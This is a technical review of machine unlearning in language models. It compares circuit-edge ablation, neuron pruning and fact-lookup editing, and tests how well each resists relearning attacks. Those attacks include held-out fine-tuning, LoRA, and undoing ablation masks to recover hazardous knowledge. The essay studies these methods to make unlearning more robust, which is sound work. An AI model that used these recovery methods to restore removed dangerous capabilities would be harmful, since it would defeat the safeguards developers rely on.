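# Combining circuit-level ablation with robustness to relearning in machine unlearning

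## Unlearning, relearning and what a structured target is

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen capability and keeps the rest. Interest in it first grew because of privacy law, which lets people ask a company to delete their data, even though a model trained on those data still carries traces of them. With large language models, the reasons expanded to include removing copyrighted text and knowledge that would help someone make a pathogen or break into a computer network. Retraining without the unwanted data would solve the problem, but it is prohibitively expensive for a large model. Developers therefore modify the trained model instead, but a short round of further training, called fine-tuning, can often bring back much of what the model lost. Fine-tuning an unlearned model to measure how much returns, and how fast,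 is called a relearning attack.

Researchers have tried to make unlearning last in two ways. Some define the target partly by its location in the model, then cut connections, prune groups of weights or edit only the components that look up a fact. Others train the model against a simulated attacker. Latent adversarial training, for example, trains the model to behave well while an adversary perturbs its internal activations. It is still unclear whether combining the two approaches works better than using either alone.

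### The unlearning objective

Most methods start from two collections of data. The forget set represents what the model should lose, and the retain set what it should keep. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe the ideal result as a model that behaves like one trained on the retain set alone. Since that reference model is usually too expensive to build, a developer minimises a combined loss instead, which Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write in essentially this form:

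$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a loss is a score that training reduces. The forget term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. Its simplest version is the ordinary training loss with the sign reversed, a method called gradient ascent. A language model's ordinary loss is low when the model gives high probability to the correct next token (a word or a piece of one), so training on the reversed loss lowers that probability. The retain term is usually the ordinary loss on the retain set, but it can instead measure how far the new model's predictions have drifted from the old model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The retain coefficient λ sets how much damage elsewhere the developer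 will accept for a given amount of forgetting.

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. If the retain weight λ is zero, only the gradient ascent remains, and the model tends to collapse because the reversed loss has no lower bound and the optimiser can keep reducing it. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows the collapse by using a forget term that levels off as the probability of the unwanted text falls. Another common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disrupts the model's internal activations on hazardous text and keeps them close to their original values on harmless text.

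Gradient difference computes its loss only from the model's outputs and can update every weight. Its target is unstructured, in that the loss does not depend on where the model stores the knowledge.

### The parts of a transformer

A structured forget target is a goal stated over named parts of the model. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, divide conveniently into such parts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes a transformer as a set of components that add their outputs to a running total. The model keeps this total as a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which starts as a numerical code for that token. Components in each layer read from the residual stream and add their results back, so at any depth it is the sum of the original code and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention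 heads carry information from one token's vector to another's. The heads within a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are summed. An MLP layer (a small feed-forward network) follows the heads and transforms each token's vector separately.

Because the stream is a sum, anyone can write out a component's input term by term. Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, do this for GPT-2 Small, an early and small language model. An attention head in layer *i* receives

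$$S_i = I + \sum_{i'<i}\Big(M_{i'} + \sum_{j} A_{i',j}\Big)$$

where *I* is the token's original code, $M_{i'}$ the output of the MLP layer at depth *i'*, and $A_{i',j}$ the output of head *j* at that depth. Each term in each component's sum is a pathway, or edge. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers; with the input and the output that makes 158 nodes, joined by 11,611 edges. A circuit is the set of components and edges that together produce a given behaviour. A structured target might be a list of edges to disable, or a handful of MLP layers that the developer may change while everything else stays fixed.

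### Ablation, zeroed weights and restricted updates

Three operations on these parts are easy to confuse, and they leave an attacker in quite different positions.

Ablating a pathway means changing one term in the sum that a component receives as input while the model runs. Zero ablation replaces the term with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over the training data. The source component still computes its output, and every other downstream component still receives it. The weights do not change. Generally, no particular weight corresponds to a pathway, since a head has one output matrix that serves all later components, and a later component has one input matrix for all its inputs. Anyone with the weights can easily undo an ablation that exists only in the code that runs the model by running the model without that code.

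Setting weights to zero changes the stored model, so the change is kept when the model is copied. Zeroing a head's output matrix removes that head's contribution to every later component, which is much less selective than removing one edge. Further training can generally move the weights off zero again.

A developer can restrict gradient updates by picking some components for the unlearning loss to change and freezing the others. This doesn't silence any component. Picking the components by measuring their part in the behaviour is called localisation. Qiu and colleagues separate how to modify parameters from which ones to modify, and treat the two choices as freely combinable. Gradient difference, for example, can run on the whole model or on two of its layers. The risk is that frozen components keep whatever information they store.

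### An attacker with the weights

How much relearning matters depends on who is trying to recover the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers ranging from black-box, who can only send prompts and read answers, to white-box, who have full access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access. A company that keeps its weights private can let customers fine-tune a model through its interface and then apply unlearning before serving the result. When the weights are released, unlearning happens first and the attacker trains the model afterwards.

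Nor does the attacker need the computing budget of a laboratory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*, where the rank *r* is far smaller than *d* or *k*. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with a rank of 8 then has about 66,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from the model the attacker downloaded. After training, the attacker can add *BA* to the weights and run the model at its normal speed. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

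### The WMDP benchmark

Much of the evidence on relearning comes from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Other editions differ somewhat in size. The questions cover knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of dangerous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous facts themselves would have defeated the purpose. A low score suggests that a model lacks what someone would need to make a weapon, but a high score is weaker evidence that the model could help make one, since it may have the facts and be unable to combine them into a plan.

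Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%, and a developer who wants to remove the knowledge aims for about that score. A much lower score would be suspicious, because a model that was guessing would not miss the right answer so consistently.

A little fine-tuning can be enough to raise accuracy from 25% again. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports an attack on Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, after unlearning with NPO. Three passes of fine-tuning on samples from the forget set raised accuracy on the biology questions from 26% to 51%. In a second test, which varied the number of samples, sixty samples raised it to 63%. Sixty samples can hardly contain the answers to a whole benchmark, so most of that knowledge was presumably still in the weights. But when the attacker trains on the same material that the model was supposed to lose, some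 of the recovery may be new learning, and the accuracy score can't distinguish this from knowledge that was still there.

### Held-out relearning

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to separate them. Their standard for removal is strict. Take the question whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If a method has removed the answer, the unlearned weights should look the same, apart from the randomness of training, whichever year was true. In the language of information theory, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. Nobody can compute that for a real model, so the test estimates it with an attack:

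1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, so that learning some gives no help in guessing the rest.
2. Split them at random into a training part T and a validation part V.
3. Unlearn both T and V.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T only.
5. Measure accuracy on V.

The attacker never sees the facts in V. If accuracy on them rises anyway, the fine-tuning cannot have taught them, so they must have been in the model all along. The attack undid a general tendency not to output such answers. Unlearning that leaves the knowledge in the model but keeps it out of the answers is called suppression. Removal would destroy whatever stores the knowledge, and accuracy on V would then stay near chance however long the attacker trained on T.

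Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 8B for most experiments, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Their datasets covered the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, WMDP questions filtered to reduce overlap, and invented birthdays. They ran the unlearning on plain prose and the attack on multiple-choice questions, so that a method could not pass by disrupting only one format. They tuned each method to reduce accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%, and they used the best of several learning rates for the attack. The main measure, the recovery rate, is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning.

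In 2024, Deeb and Roger found a recovery rate of at least 88% for every method they tried on facts from pretraining, including gradient difference, RMU and training on false answers. The recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's success, because guessing alone keeps it above zero. If the original model scored 60%, an unlearned model with nothing left would still show a recovery rate of about 42%, though that is well below 88%. Weakening the retain term did not help much. When they pushed RMU on the event years until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, the attack still recovered most of the forgotten answers.

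The results differed for the invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning. After unlearning with gradient difference or false answers, the recovery rate stayed below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning leaves shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Whatever the cause, a method that succeeds on freshly taught synthetic facts may fail on knowledge from pretraining, so benchmarks built from synthetic facts deserve some suspicion.

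They also used the birthdays to deliberately create a case where unlearning hides facts instead of removing them, which shows the risk of limiting unlearning to certain layers. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the model's layers with the second half frozen, reaching 98% accuracy, then froze the first half and unlearned by updating only the second. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to be forgotten and was still 82% on those they wanted to keep. The facts remained in the first half, which unlearning had not changed, and the attack quickly restored accuracy to 83%.

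High recovery is strong evidence of suppression, but low recovery is weaker evidence of removal. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a separate part of the model, so that exposing some would not expose others. An editing method that works fact by fact might do this. The test also needs independent facts, which rules out a skill such as programming. If unlearning has damaged the whole model, recovery can be misleadingly low or high. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes models that gradient-based unlearning had ruined. Three of them, built on Llama-3.1-8B, regained almost nothing under attack because they stayed broken. A ruined Zephyr model gained 17 percentage points on the forgotten material while its general accuracy rose from 26% to 55%, which looks more like repair of the whole model than recovery of particular facts. Among models that still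 worked, the methods with the best scores before the attack showed the most recovery after it.

A method's intended effect is a poor guide to its actual effect. Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by intention. They put gradient ascent under removal, and put RMU and methods that locate and prune parameters under suppression. On pretrained facts, the attack undid both gradient difference and RMU. Shankar and colleagues reviewed work up to mid-2026 and found no method that achieves forgetting in the strict sense of matching a retrained model.

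The 88% figure is for methods from 2024, and some newer ones do better on the same kind of test. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) claims thirty times the robustness of its baselines on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, but the absolute gain could still be small if the baselines had very little robustness. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes a more careful comparison, between models with nearly the same forget-set accuracy before the attack, and finds that adding its own method lowers held-out accuracy after the attack. The result depends as much on the attacker's effort as on the defence. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods on 255 held-out biology questions and found that none prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough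 learning rates. That attack ran until accuracy passed 60%, above the original model's 51%, so some of the gain was probably new learning from related questions.

### Four cases

A developer can choose a structured or an unstructured target, and can add a defence against relearning or leave it out.

| | No defence against relearning | With a defence against relearning |
|---|---|---|
| **Unstructured target** | Gradient difference over all the weights | The same kind of loss, plus training against a simulated attacker |
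| **Structured target** | Cutting pathways, pruning groups of weights or editing chosen components | A structured target and training against a simulated attacker together |

Held-out relearning gives all four a common measure if the models start with the same forget accuracy and general ability. If structure adds no resistance, a structured target with a defence should do no better after the attack than an unstructured target with the same defence. Lower held-out accuracy for the structured target would mean that the choice of components adds resistance beyond what the defence provides. The combination could also do worse, for instance if changing only a few components leaves the rest of the model able to supply the same knowledge.

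## Forgetting by cutting pathways or pruning groups of weights

A loss computed from outputs, such as gradient difference, rewards any change that makes the forget text improbable, and the easiest change is often to keep the model from expressing the knowledge without removing it. The high recovery rates under held-out relearning are consistent with that explanation. The argument for a structured target is that if a developer breaks the components that produce a behaviour, an attacker has to rebuild them from data, which should take longer than undoing a general reluctance to answer.

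Li and colleagues also argue that ablating edges is less prone to overfitting than fine-tuning. Examples of a bad behaviour are usually few, because someone has to find them, while a model has millions or billions of weights. Fine-tuning can therefore score well by making the model memorise the listed examples and give them low probability, while otherwise behaving as before. The loss encourages this, since ordinary training data contain unlisted examples of the same behaviour and the retain term rewards the model for predicting them. A method that can only switch edges on or off, of which GPT-2 Small has 11,611, has much less room to memorise. It also only removes information from components, so it is unlikely to add knowledge or reorganise the model's reasoning, as fine-tuning can.

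### Learning which pathways to cut

Nobody can try every possible set of cuts, so Li and colleagues make each cut a matter of degree and let gradient descent find the set. An edge *e* from component A to component B gets a mask weight $w_e$ between 0 and 1, and B receives

$$w_e \, v_A + (1 - w_e)\, \mu_A$$

where $v_A$ is A's real output and $\mu_A$ the ablated value, either zero or A's average. With zero ablation and a mask weight of 0.75, B gets three quarters of A's signal. All the mask weights start at 1, which leaves the model as it was. Training then adjusts the mask *W* to minimise

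$$L_{\text{train}}(W) - \alpha\, L_{\text{behaviour}}(W) + \lambda(t)\, R(W)$$

The first two terms are gradient difference again, with α setting how much the bad behaviour counts. The third term penalises cuts, and λ here is the weight of that penalty, which grows during training. Li and colleagues found that increasing the penalty encourages training to find cuts that remove the behaviour and then restore the edges that don't need to be cut. At the end, they round mask weights at or below a threshold to 0 and the rest to 1.

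The penalty printed for GPT-2 contradicts this description. It is the sum of the mask weights, $R = \sum_e w_e$, which equals 11,611 with every edge intact and 0 with every edge gone, so minimising it would encourage cuts. Yet Li and colleagues write in a footnote that the term should penalise a large set of cuts, and they contrast their wish for few ablations with the usual aim of pruning. Their appendix, on a classifier of handwritten digits, gives a formula that does fit:

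$$R = \sum_e \sqrt{1 - w_e}$$

This is zero for an intact model. The square root also discourages partial cuts, because two half-cut edges add about 1.41 to it and one complete cut adds 1. The schedule for GPT-2 supports the same reading. It sets λ(*t*) to (*t* − 20)/10,000, which is negative until *t* reaches 20, so a penalty on cuts would reward cutting at first and discourage it later, as Li and colleagues describe. The printed sum would reverse that order. It is most likely a misprint, though only the code behind the reported masks could confirm this.

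### Twelve cuts in GPT-2

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues tried to remove toxic writing. Their training data was 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, and their bad examples were posts from a 4chan board that an automatic classifier had scored above 0.9 for toxicity. Zero ablation led to 12 cuts, and mean ablation, with a slightly smaller α, led to 84.

They compared the cuts with three ways of changing the weights. Joint fine-tuning minimises the same two loss terms without a mask. Task arithmetic fine-tunes a copy of the model on toxic text and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. Gradient ascent has no retain term. In the results below, toxicity is the score a second classifier gives the model's continuations, on the prompts where the original model scored above 0.9.

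| | Toxicity on the worst prompts | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.944 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges cut | 0.567 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 edges cut | 0.441 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.008 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.631 | 5.357 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
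| Gradient ascent | 0.013 | 21.339 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

Cutting about 0.1% of the edges removed a good part of the toxicity and barely affected performance elsewhere. Joint fine-tuning removed nearly all of it but made the model much less coherent after a toxic passage. The rise in loss from 4.617 to 7.402 means the correct next token typically got about a sixteenth of its former probability. The comparison somewhat favors the cuts, since the methods ended at very different levels of toxicity. A model fine-tuned only until its toxicity reached 0.567 might have stayed coherent as well.

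Li and colleagues define removing a behaviour as reaching a high loss on it, but the 12 cuts barely raised the loss on toxic text and the 84 cuts slightly lowered it. Task arithmetic did better on this measure, although Li and colleagues claim that the 12 cuts beat it on every measure. The ablated models write fewer toxic continuations but still predict toxic text about as well as the original. That looks like a change in what the model tends to say. They are fairly open about this, and describe their aim as breaking behaviours rather than erasing information. Li and colleagues report no relearning test.

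A dozen cuts may also be too few for many facts. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) compares the circuits behind samples that a model forgets easily with those behind samples that are hard to forget. The easy samples rely on a small set of edges that recur across circuits, mostly MLP edges in the early and middle layers. The hard samples rely on many edges that circuits rarely share, so forgetting them takes coordinated changes across all of them. These edges are also deeper in the model and more often involve attention. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a small cut works best on samples that are already easy to forget.

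A behaviour can also survive a cut through alternative routes. Most circuit researchers look for edges that are sufficient for a behaviour, forming a path from input to output, while Li and colleagues look for necessary edges, whose removal cuts every path. *CLUE* (2025), a later unlearning method, uses learned edge masks to extract one circuit from the forget set and another from the retain set, then determines whether components combine their inputs like an AND gate or an OR gate. Removing one input disables an AND gate, but an OR gate keeps working until the developer has removed all of its inputs.

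### Writing a cut into the weights

All of these cuts in GPT-2 exist only while the model runs. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), a study of a different architecture that also has a residual stream, gives the operation for one edge from layer *i* to layer *j*:

$$\text{new input}_j = \text{input}_j - \text{output}_i + \text{replacement}_i$$

The program has to keep $\text{output}_i$ separately and subtract it only for *j*. An attacker who has the weights can skip the subtraction, which requires no fine-tuning.

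In general, this problem can't be fixed by editing the later head's weights to have the same effect as the mask. Li and colleagues note that an edge between two heads need not correspond to particular weights. Let *s* be the residual stream that the later head reads, *o* the part of it that the earlier head wrote, and *W* the matrix that the later head applies to its input. Cutting the edge requires *W*(*s* − *o*), but editing the matrix can only produce *W′s*, for some new matrix *W′*. If two passages produce the same *s* with different values of *o*, the later head should respond differently to them after the cut, but *W′s* is the same for both. The normalisation that a transformer applies before each head doesn't help, because it also receives only the total *s*.

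The developer could approximate the cut in the weights, but each method has drawbacks. One is to remove from the later head's input every direction the earlier head can write to. In GPT-2 Small, a head can write to at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, but 144 heads and 12 MLP layers share the stream, so the later head would lose other signals as well. Deleting the earlier head's output matrix is simpler but far less selective. The developer could also train the whole model to imitate its ablated version. That would store the effect of the cut in the weights, but the result is another fine-tuned model, with no obvious reason to resist relearning better than other fine-tuned models do.

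*CRISP* (2025) trains an intervention into the weights in roughly this way, but uses features instead of edges. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents an internal activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, many of which people can interpret. The method selects features that are more active on the target text than on the retain text, then trains the model to suppress them when it processes target text. Because the change is in the weights, an attacker cannot undo it by removing a mask, but can still train against the suppression.

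The problem disappears when each edge corresponds to one weight, as in the digit classifier with 50 hidden neurons in Li and colleagues' appendix. Using 30 images of the digit 3, they cut 400 of about 38,000 edges. Accuracy on new images of 3 fell from nearly perfect to 21%, where chance was 20%, while accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%. A developer could store those cuts by setting the weights to zero.

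### From single weights to whole groups

Pruning targets parts of the model that have their own weights. For example, deleting the incoming and outgoing weights of a neuron in an MLP layer deletes the neuron. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) describes two unlearning methods that prune neurons. DEPN chooses which neurons to remove by a cumulative gradient tied to private data, and Selective Pruning chooses them by their relative importance.

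Pruning can help even when it has nothing to do with the forget set. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, first removed the smallest weights from image classifiers and only then applied ordinary unlearning methods. They bound the distance between a model that has unlearned one data point by gradient ascent and a model retrained without it:

$$e(m) = O\big(\eta^2\, t\, \lVert m \odot (\theta_t - \theta_0) \rVert_2\, \sigma(m)\big)$$

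Here η is the learning rate, *t* is the number of training steps, and $\theta_t - \theta_0$ is how far training has moved each weight. The mask *m* is 0 for a pruned weight and 1 for a surviving one, so every pruned weight drops out of the sum. σ(*m*) measures how sharply the loss curves along the surviving weights. Pruning more weights lowers the bound.

The actual error does not necessarily fall when its upper bound does, but the experiments agree with the theory. Fine-tuning on the remaining data was the least effective way to make the unpruned classifier forget a class of images, but it improved greatly once more than 90% of the weights were pruned. At 99%, gains in forgetting began to come with lower accuracy on other images. Jia and colleagues measured running time, accuracy on three sets of images, and whether an outsider could tell that the model had trained on the forgotten images.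 None of these tests measures how well the forgetting survives further training.

Pruning single weights can leave every neuron in place with a few holes in it. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, use a penalty called group lasso that removes whole units. They divide the weights θ into groups, such as everything that belongs to one neuron, and add up the lengths of the groups:

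$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Training minimises the loss on the skill to be kept, plus λ times this penalty. The penalty pulls every group towards zero with the same strength, whatever the group's length, so small groups reach zero. If one step shortens each group by 1 and stops at zero, a neuron with weights (3, 4), of length 5, becomes (2.4, 3.2), while one with weights (0.3, 0.4), of length 0.5, becomes (0, 0). A penalty on squared length pulls in proportion to length. If it took the first neuron to (2.4, 3.2), it would take the second only to (0.24, 0.32), and further steps would never bring it exactly to zero.

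The loss on the kept skill can oppose shrinking a group of weights toward zero, and the group survives if that opposition is strong enough. Ordinary gradient steps tend to leave unwanted groups near zero rather than exactly at zero, so a researcher still has to delete them. In an experiment on digits, Michaud and colleagues deleted a neuron when the length of its weight vector fell below 0.05.

### A skill that did not come back

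The clearest result with group lasso comes from a synthetic task. The input is a string of bits, and the network must determine whether certain bits contain an odd or an even number of ones. Each of six control bits selects a subtask, which has its own three bits among the other eighteen. When control bits 0, 1 and 2 are all on, the answer depends on all nine bits from those three subtasks. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on two families of subtasks, 0 to 2 and 3 to 5, then tried to remove the combined skill of the second family while keeping that of the first.

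Combined skills are very hard to learn from combined examples alone. In a related version of the task with sixteen bits, none of 40 networks trained only on combined examples learned the combined skill within two billion samples. When the data also included the simple subtasks, 27 of 40 succeeded. So if an unlearned combined skill returns after brief training on combined examples alone, some of the mechanism behind it must have survived.

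To measure recovery, Michaud and colleagues trained the network for another 1,000 steps after pruning, with the pruned neurons either removed from the architecture or fixed at zero, and measured how much accuracy returned. They judged 1,000 steps too few to learn a combined skill from scratch. They describe this procedure only for the skill they wanted to keep, but for the unwanted skill they presumably trained on examples of that skill.

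Pruning alone gave mixed results. It removed as many as possible of the neurons that mattered least to the first skill, while still allowing 98% accuracy on that skill to be recovered. In many networks, some of the second skill was still recoverable because the two skills shared neurons, but in others it was gone. The result depended on the network's width and random starting weights.

They then trained with group lasso before pruning, on the first skill only, with λ at 0.001 for 10,000 steps. This let them prune more neurons without losing the first skill. They could not recover the second skill at any level of pruning, even when most neurons remained, so the extra training must have done much of the unlearning before they pruned any neurons.

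The result is encouraging for the idea that destroying the mechanism behind a skill makes the skill harder to relearn, but it is narrow. Training for 10,000 steps on one skill might make a network forget another even without a penalty, and Michaud and colleagues describe no control run without one. A real attacker would not have to stop after 1,000 steps, leave pruned neurons at zero or train only on combined examples. The obvious first step would be to train on the simple subtasks, since they made the combined skill learnable in the first place.

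### Language models

In the same paper, Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, while trying to preserve its ability on Python code. Group lasso again made the model easier to prune but slightly reduced its accuracy on Python. Pruning without the penalty and then retraining on Python was more efficient, so group lasso had no clear advantage for making a small specialist model. They did not test what the pruned language models had forgotten outside Python, so only the parity network results support the claim that group lasso unlearns robustly.

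Another experiment casts doubt on whether a language model has separate parts to keep. Michaud and colleagues compared removing the components with the lowest estimated importance for Python with removing components at random. In one case, where they removed half the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's dimensions, pruning by importance did better at first, but after 5,365 steps of retraining the two losses were about 1.300 and 1.301. If Python depended on its own set of neurons, random pruning should have done lasting damage.

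The importance scores may be part of the problem. They are quick estimates from gradients, which Michaud and colleagues checked against the effect of actually removing each component. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for dimensions of the residual stream, so choosing those dimensions by score was close to choosing them at random. They also say that a more sophisticated pruning strategy might separate skills better. Even so, a language model that lost half its neurons quickly regained a skill with modest retraining on it, which suggests that skills removed by unlearning could also return quickly.

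### Few cuts or few surviving parts

For Li and colleagues, sparsity means making few cuts, and they leave 99.9% of the edges intact. Michaud and colleagues instead want few parts to survive, so they use a penalty to remove whatever the kept skill doesn't need.

A developer who makes few cuts needs examples of the behaviour to remove, and everything else stays by default. This suits a general-purpose model that should forget one dangerous subject. It also leaves an attacker with nearly all of the original network, and the GPT-2 mask leaves every original weight.

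A developer who wants a model to keep only a few skills doesn't need examples of the unwanted ones. The group lasso penalty removed the second parity skill without a forget set, which is useful when nobody can list every dangerous capability a model has. But harmless skills disappear along with harmful ones unless the training data exercise them. A company could accept that loss in a model that only writes Python. A general assistant would need training data that cover almost everything it does, which would leave much less for the penalty to remove.

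## Forgetting by editing only the components that store a fact

A developer can also leave every component in place and train only the ones that supply the unwanted facts. Developers usually do this for precision, because the frozen components keep their other functions. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) go further, claiming that training the right components also makes the model resist relearning, even without a simulated attacker in training. Earlier studies had found that localisation does little for model editing, but Guo, Syed and colleagues reply that the outcome depends on how the developer finds the components.

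### Two ways to locate a fact

Guo and colleagues rely on interpretability research that splits factual recall into stages. Given the prompt "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of", the early layers combine the tokens of the name. In the next stage, called fact lookup, several MLP layers add facts about the person, including the sport, to the residual stream at the position of the name. Then, in attribute extraction, later components carry the sport to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer.

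Most automatic localisation methods measure only how a component affects the model's answer. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and records how much the output changes. Causal tracing does this directly, and attribution patching approximates it quickly with gradients. Guo and colleagues call both output tracing. They expect extraction components to score highest, because those components act directly on the answer, while the lookup layers affect it only through the extraction components. Unlearning at the extraction stage would then leave the sport in the residual stream. A differently worded question might retrieve it through another pathway, and fine-tuning might repair the original pathway.

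The scores mostly fit this account. In Gemma-7B, both methods scored later MLP layers higher than the lookup layers. In Gemma-2-9B, however, causal tracing picked out some of the lookup layers, so the two kinds of localisation can overlap.

To find the lookup layers for sports, Guo and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. Probe accuracy rose steeply across layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so these layers presumably add the information about the sport. Some attention heads after layer 2 also affected how the model represented the sport, but Guo and colleagues edited only the MLP layers.

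Probes need a small set of possible answers, which the varied facts in the CounterFact dataset don't have. For those facts they used path patching, which changes the signal along a single pathway. They first looked for heads and MLP layers that directly affect the score gap between the right answer and a wrong one, and treated those as the extraction mechanism. Then they selected the MLP layers with the largest effect through that mechanism. Those lookup layers are still a large target, with about 1.13 billion weights for 16 facts.

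### Replacing the sports of chosen athletes

In the main experiment, Guo and colleagues picked 16 or 64 athletes from a set of 1,567 and trained three models, of seven to nine billion parameters, to give each athlete a wrong sport. The loss was

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{injection}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{retain}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{text}}$$

where the first term rewards the false answer, the second rewards correct answers about other athletes, and the third is the ordinary loss on general text. Only the chosen components could change. The alternatives to fact lookup were output tracing, random components, random MLP layers, all the MLP layers and the whole model. Lookup, output tracing and the random components had equal numbers of trainable weights.

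All of these choices worked about equally well on prompts in the training format. But on multiple-choice questions about the same facts, models edited at the lookup layers chose the new sport more often than the others did, by more than 40%.

This training replaces a fact instead of trying to remove it. Another experiment tried to remove facts by lowering the probability of the correct sport for every basketball player. In the results below, MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

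| Components trained | Basketball players, training format | Basketball players, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.613 |
| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.595 |
| All MLP layers | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.606 |
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 0.602 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.611 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.612 |

Output tracing failed badly here, since changing the format brought back most of the answers. Training the whole model gave results much closer to those of fact lookup, and both methods scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports. These models had therefore probably learned to avoid the answer "basketball", which doesn't require removing the information about who plays it.

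### Relearning from half the athletes

Guo and colleagues tested relearning following Deeb and Roger's held-out design, fine-tuning each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and testing it on the other half. The attack ran for 20 iterations and used LoRA at rank 512 on every linear layer. At that rank, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix gets about 4.2 million trainable parameters, so the attack could change the weights a great deal. It recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information from models edited using output tracing, but only about 20% from those edited using fact lookup.

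In the appendix, fact lookup still had the lowest recovery, but editing the whole model, all MLP layers, random MLP layers or random components came close. The test is therefore good evidence that output tracing picks a bad place to edit, but weak evidence that fact lookup picks an especially good one, because fine-tuning the whole model would have given much of the same resistance to relearning.

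The attack also trained on only 8 or 32 athletes, far fewer than the 628 facts in Deeb and Roger's attack. More data might have raised recovery for every choice of components. The 20% figure is also hard to interpret because the models had learned false answers. If it is plain accuracy, it is below the 33% expected from guessing among three sports, which suggests that the models still tended to give the false sports they had learned. The true sports could still have been stored in the weights.

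The other tasks do not show whether the choice of components affects relearning. In one, the model had been trained to say that every player of a sport plays golf. Relearning restored full accuracy whichever components had been edited, because half the players reveal the answer for the rest. On CounterFact, the attack recovered no more than 7% whichever components had been edited, even when the whole model had been, so the choice of components cannot explain the resistance there. Guo and colleagues conclude that the attack was too weak for those facts. The evidence on relearning therefore comes from a single task with three possible answers.

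Another attack leaves the weights unchanged and optimises a few artificial embeddings at the end of the prompt. It usually recovered little of the forgotten knowledge. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, where accuracy on held-out athletes passed 60% after output tracing but stayed under 40% after fact lookup, training all the MLP layers or training the whole model. Fact lookup again resisted the attack clearly better than output tracing, but not clearly better than using no localisation.

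### Probes and edits of equal size

To test whether an edit had changed the stored fact, Guo and colleagues trained new probes on the model's activations for athletes whose sports they had not edited, then applied them to the edited athletes. After edits to the components located by output tracing, the probes found the true sport with almost 100% accuracy in the early layers. After edits to the fact-lookup components, they found the true sport least often and began to find the false one earliest.

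Some of this follows from the design. Training can change a layer's activations on a given prompt only by changing that layer or an earlier one, so a method that edits mostly late layers leaves the early activations largely unchanged. Facts can survive in unchanged layers, as they did in the frozen first half of the model in Deeb and Roger's experiment with birthdays. Whole-model training doesn't have this limitation, and in Gemma-2-9B it was also competitive with fact lookup on the probes. A simple classifier can also miss information that the model holds in a more complicated form. The probe results are consistent with removal at the lookup layers, but they do not establish it.

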